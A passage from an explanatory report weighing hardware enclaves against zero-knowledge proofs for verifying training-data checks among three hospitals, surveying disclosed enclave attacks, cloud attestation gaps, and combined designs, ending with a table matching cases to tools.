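Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) give the same reason for not planning mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't fix current processors. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

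AMD has mitigated at least one attack that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD released firmware mitigations for it in December 2025.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a guarded data centre offers better protection, since these attacks require someone to install a device in the machine. The hospitals could therefore insist on a large cloud company. But three further attacks need no physical access:

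- **Fabricked.** According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed this attack in April 2026. It lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations.
- **TDXRay.** *TDXRay* (2026) presents a side-channel attack on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. It is available to a cloud operator who controls the host's software. The researchers notified Intel and several large users of the technology in November 2025.
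- **Root seed extraction.** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys, using software alone.

Chip makers can often fix software flaws. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, for instance, lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a flaw that a privileged attacker could have exploited. But if hospitals move their enclave to a data centre because it has guards, they also give the cloud company more opportunity to exploit any remaining software flaw.

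Side channels are a particular problem for enclaves on someone else's machine. A program that handles patients over 60 differently may use different parts of memory for them, and the host may be able to observe this. The hospitals can reduce the leak by writing programs that perform the same operations for every record, as a circuit does. Such programs take skill to write and run more slowly. Hospital B's computers can leak in the same way while they generate a proof, but no other party controls them.

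### Confirming where the machine is

An ordinary attestation may not show whether the machine is in a data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the three largest cloud providers. Google's attestation for Intel and AMD enclaves had no signature showing that the machine belonged to Google. The engineer could run the same firmware at home and get an attestation that looked identical.

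Microsoft does add such a signature, but customers can't confirm that the software running beneath their program matches the published source code. Amazon's Nitro attestations are the easiest to check because Amazon signs everything itself, but for the same reason customers have to trust Amazon completely.

Schnabl and colleagues count on Nitro's full-memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access. But according to the essay, Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with access to the machine. Hospitals that need this protection should check that the exact type of server they rent provides it.

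Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a cloud provider sign for the processors it controls. The software for the standard wasn't available when the essay appeared. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places.

A government could also force a cloud company to cooperate through a legal order, and guards and locked doors don't protect against that. The essay cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer.

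### Checking later, and recovering from a break

Anyone can check an enclave's signature later, just as they can check a SNARK. Duddu and colleagues once objected that enclaves would require special hardware on both sides, but in *Laminator* the auditor only has to check signatures and hashes. The signed result is therefore practical for a large group, such as thousands of customers, as well as a small one, such as three hospitals.

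An enclave's signature is good evidence only while its attestation key is secret. Someone who steals the key can sign any result for any program, and auditors can't tell it from a real one. A timestamped public log limits the damage because the thief can't backdate entries to before the theft, but auditors may not know when the theft happened.

The loss of secrecy is worse because nobody can reverse it. If hospital B sends its table to a fake enclave with a valid-looking attestation, the attacker has the records for good. By contrast, a faulty circuit might let hospital B prove something false, but that doesn't expose its patients. The hospital can fix the circuit and make a new proof from the same commitment. (A mistake in the random masks that hide the data would be more serious, since anyone could try to extract records from proofs already published.)

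Attestations also identify the firmware, so an auditor can reject machines without the latest security update. This check doesn't help if the weakness is in the hardware or the attacker has the root secret from which the keys are derived.

### The case against proprietary chips

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give two reasons not to base verification of large AI training runs on special hardware. A handful of companies own the designs, and an international agreement can't depend on trust in any one firm's supply chain. New chips built for verification would also take six to ten years to design, certify and install, compared with about three years for a prototype of their proof system. Open designs would reduce the dependence on a few companies but would take even longer, because countries would have to agree on them.

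The first reason is strong for rival governments but weaker for three hospitals in one country, which probably already store their patient records on machines with Intel or AMD processors. The second reason concerns chips that don't exist yet, but hospitals can rent an enclave today.

Their own design also relies on some trusted hardware, because it needs a device to record network traffic. In the long run, they want the auditor to own and install this device. For early users, they accept network cards that attest their own firmware, which they consider more vulnerable to attacks on the firmware or supply chain.

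Defenders of enclaves reply that proofs are too slow, and *Laminator* makes this argument about cryptographic protection for machine learning in general. The argument is hard to dispute for a large corpus, because an enclave can slow a program down by only about a tenth, while a zkVM can make it more than 10,000 times slower. Checking only random samples would avoid most of the work but could miss rare poisoned documents. The argument is much weaker for tables like hospital B's. Proofs about counts, ranges and means take seconds or minutes, so the hospitals gain little by trusting a chip maker's enclave instead.

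### Combining the two methods

A published commitment improves almost any enclave check. Hospital B commits to its table before it learns which tests will be run, then sends the encrypted records and salts to the enclave. The enclave rebuilds the Merkle tree, compares the root with the published one, runs the tests and signs the root together with the result. The hashing takes very little time when it isn't done inside a zero-knowledge proof.

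The same commitment can then support zero-knowledge proofs. The hospitals could use proofs for short, important statements, such as the number of records, their ranges and their presence in the registry. They could leave checks for near-duplicates, and checks that use large classifiers or handwritten filters, to the enclave. If someone broke the enclave's attestation, the auditor would lose confidence only in the enclave's results. *Laminator*'s design lets auditors combine attestations with zero-knowledge proofs in this way.

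An auditor can also use proofs to check the enclave's work. Suppose the enclave reports that a classifier found no harmful passages in a large corpus. The auditor picks 300 passages at random, and the contributor proves the classifier's result for each one. If the classifier would flag at least 1% of the corpus's passages, the auditor has at least a 95% chance of discovering that the report is false.

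An enclave could also make the proofs. The three hospitals could send their records to one enclave, which would compute a joint statistic and prove it correct. An attacker who broke the enclave could then obtain the records but couldn't get a false statistic accepted.

Using enclaves from two manufacturers makes results harder to forge but makes the records more likely to leak. Suppose each enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. If auditors require the same result from both, an attacker has to break both to forge it, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But both enclaves hold the records, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises to 9.75%. Schnabl and colleagues recognise the same trade-off.

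MPC can protect the records in this arrangement. Each enclave would hold only a random-looking share of every record, so a thief would need to break every enclave to read the data. The Ritual engineer's essay recommends MPC for this purpose but warns that it adds delay and network traffic. The hospitals would lose much of the speed that made enclaves attractive.

### Invented records and the choice of tool

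Neither method can detect invented data from a plausible source. If hospital B invents eight patients with the right ages, the enclave calculates the same χ² value of 5 and signs the same "pass". An enclave can run more elaborate tests than a circuit, such as searching for suspiciously similar patients across the three hospitals, but carefully invented records can pass those too. *Laminator* leaves it to outside certifiers to address where the data came from.

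| Case | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals check one another's counts, ranges and means before joint training | Interactive proofs | They take seconds or minutes, and the records stay with each hospital |
| Many customers want to check a simple statistic years later | SNARK with a published commitment | Anyone can check it without relying on a chip maker's keys |
| A contributor runs the check on its own machine | Proof | A contributor with physical access could forge an attestation |
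| Rival governments don't trust each other's chip suppliers | Proofs, on random samples if the data are very large | No company's supply chain has to be trustworthy |
| Hospitals search pooled images for near-duplicates | Enclave in a guarded data centre, with published commitments | The proof could take weeks |
| A language model screens a large text corpus for rare problems | GPU enclave, with proofs on a random sample | Proving every result is too expensive, and the sample tests the enclave's report |
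| The auditor's tests must also stay secret | Enclave with a program that a regulator has approved | Neither side has to show its data to the other |
| A leak would be unacceptable even decades later | Proofs with a perfectly hiding commitment and statistical zero knowledge | The records never leave the hospital, and future computers can't extract them from the proofs |
| A contributor might invent its records | Neither tool alone | The hospitals need independent signatures or inspections |
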